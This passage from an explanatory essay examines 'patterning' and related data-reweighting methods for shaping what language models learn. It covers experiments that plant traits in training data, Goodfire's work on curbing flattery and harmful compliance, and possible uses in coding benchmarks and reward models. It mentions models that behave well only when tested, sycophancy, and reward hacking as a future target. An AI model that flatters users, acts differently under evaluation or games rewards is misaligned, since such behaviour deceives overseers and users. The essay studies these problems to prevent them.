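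They can then stop the model from learning a concept. In the standard theory of preference training, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β here controls how far the model may move from its starting point. If flattery adds 1 to the reward and β is 0.5, a flattering answer becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to an otherwise equal one. Subtracting a flattery score of 1 from the reward removes this factor. Trainers can also filter out the data that teaches flattery, artificially strengthen the concept during training, or add a prompt that asks for flattery. The last two methods put less pressure on the model to learn flattery itself, and the trainer removes the boost or prompt afterwards.

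Bhalla and colleagues checked this by planting traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the prompts used to train a model with 8 billion weights. All four interventions generally reduced the planted traits substantially, though removing individual tokens was less reliable for traits spread through a whole answer. Reversing the sign strengthens a trait, as with patterning, and they used this to make a model more playful.

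Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports an R² of 0.9 between its predictions of which behaviours preference training will amplify or suppress and what the model learns. This is the company's own figure for a technique it is building into a product. If the result holds up on other datasets, trainers could forecast many of the effects of preference data before starting the run. Nobody has yet done this with the LLC.

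In the case studies, Goodfire found that training on a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs made models more willing to answer harmful requests framed as fiction. It says it fixed this while keeping a similar gain in general performance. It only partly reduced invented web links, and couldn't fully remove excessive praise for nonsensical ideas about physics. It also found behaviours that nobody would have thought to test for, whereas patterning, as Wang and colleagues used it, needs a benchmark for the problem before it can start.

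### Evidence of adoption

Wang and colleagues at Resolution write that industry practice still centres on collecting and curating preference data. The published experiments on LLCs and susceptibilities described so far are research projects, and none reports that a frontier developer uses either measurement in production training.

A company could use these methods without outsiders knowing. Outsiders found signs of muP in the configuration files released with Grok-2, but reweighting training data would leave no such trace in a released model. Timaeus had presented its work at three of the largest AI companies by 2024, so some of their researchers have known about these methods for years.

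The clearest sign of commercial interest is Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, which names patterning as one of four methods that inspired the company's own work on steering what a model learns from each example. Goodfire also says that interpretability tools used during training must use little enough compute for their benefits to justify it, a requirement that slow measurements may not meet. The company expects most of the early benefit to come in post-training, and its published data tool uses sparse autoencoders instead of susceptibilities.

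Goodfire says openly that it wants better training as well as safer models. It expects models to learn from fewer examples and predicts "a dramatically better return to scale". It also says it isn't trying to create superintelligence through self-improving AI. Its customers could still use more efficient training methods for that purpose, so the effect of these methods would depend partly on who had access to them.

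### Lower loss on a coding benchmark

A developer with no safety purpose in mind could use patterning to train a model to write better code. The only observable would be the loss on a set of coding problems, which the developer would aim to lower. If three training examples have susceptibilities of −2, 0 and 2, and the target change in the loss is −1, the equation gives new weights of 1.25, 1 and 0.75. The first example gets more weight because it lowers the coding loss, and the third gets less because it raises the loss.

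With a single observable, each example's change in weight is proportional to its susceptibility. Patterning then ranks the data as a Bayesian influence function would, apart from the small difference in how the two add weight. The developer would have to decide whether sampling gives better scores than EK-FAC for the money, and whether either method works better than training small models on more of certain kinds of code and testing them.

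The reward-model experiment gives a little evidence on this, and it is discouraging. In the target with fifteen observables, Wang and colleagues pushed harder on code than on any other subject, and twice as hard as on maths. Yet accuracy rose by 22.7 points on Hard maths prompts and by only 2.1 points, less than the standard error, on Hard code prompts. The original model scored only 52.2% on code when style gave no clue, barely better than guessing, so the training pairs may have contained little for reweighting to bring out. But the target was to reduce style bias, and nobody has reported trying to lower the coding loss itself.

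If this use worked, the company would get nearly all the benefit. This use is also the easiest to adopt, because every developer already has coding benchmarks and can tell within one training run whether the score went up.

### Less style bias in a reward model

A reward model that ignores padding and formatting helps both the chatbot's users and the company that sells it. The company could also train a chatbot for longer against a reward model that is harder to exploit, which might improve the chatbot's abilities. Wang and colleagues add a safety reason, treating style as a test case for alignment because developers who can't control something this simple have little reason to expect that they can control anything more important.

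The step that solves for data weights is more useful here than in the coding case, because the target sets Hard prompts against Easy ones. The fifteen-observable calculation gave above-average weight to pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset that other researchers had built to reduce style bias, without receiving labels that identified those pairs, which suggests that the step worked. But a developer who already knew about OffsetBias could have added more of it by hand, and a published reward model named after it, with 8 billion parameters, scores 56.9% on Hard, about the same as the best patterned model.

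SteerRM and the reward correction that Bhalla and colleagues describe are also options, and both need a sparse autoencoder or some other way to detect the style. Patterning would be a stronger choice where developers can measure a bias but can't identify a feature that represents it. Wang and colleagues give sycophancy as a possible example, but they expect it to be harder because flattery is more entangled with real quality than length is with correctness.

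### One of two solutions with equal training loss

In the bracket experiment, Wang and Murfet used the LLCs of two solutions as their observables. Both solutions fitted the training data perfectly, so a developer who selected data by its effect on training loss would have had no reason to prefer one dataset over another. This use is the closest to the safety purpose, because a model that has learned to behave well and one that has learned to do so only when tested might also have the same training loss.

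Goodfire describes the same opportunity as a large unoccupied territory, a phrase it credits to Murfet, between accepting any algorithm that gives the right outputs and writing the program by hand. But targeting the LLC has a limited advantage over ordinary data selection. Wang and Murfet could tell the two bracket rules apart because they had test sequences on which the rules disagreed. Anyone with such a test can use it as a benchmark and select data by its effect on the score. Targeting the LLC is most valuable when no such test exists, but then someone has to work out by other means which solution each model has learned before measuring the LLC of either.

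Product teams also have trouble with bad shortcuts that models learn, but safety teams have a greater need for a way to prevent them. A product team can usually wait for complaints and retrain the model, while the failures that worry safety researchers might leave no chance to retrain.

### Structure or benchmark scores?

Proponents argue that their work differs from data curation because it targets a model's internal structure. Wang and Murfet call patterning the dual of interpretability because patterning means writing, rather than reading, the structure that determines how a model generalises. The experiments on the induction circuit and on brackets fit this description, but the 2026 reward-model work fits it less well because Wang and colleagues used benchmark losses as their targets. A critic could reasonably call that a new way to train for a benchmark.

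Against this, Wang and colleagues argue that averaging each loss over many settings of the weights near the trained model captures how the model reaches its answers as well as how often it is right. But they sampled weights so close to the trained model that the average may add little information beyond the loss itself. They also accept that patterning "can be read as influence-based data curation" using the posterior. The critic's description is therefore mostly fair for this experiment, though not for the earlier ones.

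Targeting benchmarks instead of internal structures made patterning more practical, because developers have plenty of benchmarks and no longer need to know which structures would help. It also made the method easier to use for improving capabilities, since a product team can substitute its own benchmark without changing any other step. But patterning now competes directly with influence functions and data curation, which already have a record of improving scores.

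Wang and colleagues suggest that patterning could next target reward hacking in the chatbot itself. They could measure reward hacking with a benchmark, as they did with style, or look for the internal structure that produces it. Looking for the structure would be harder, and the result would be less useful to a company interested only in higher scores.
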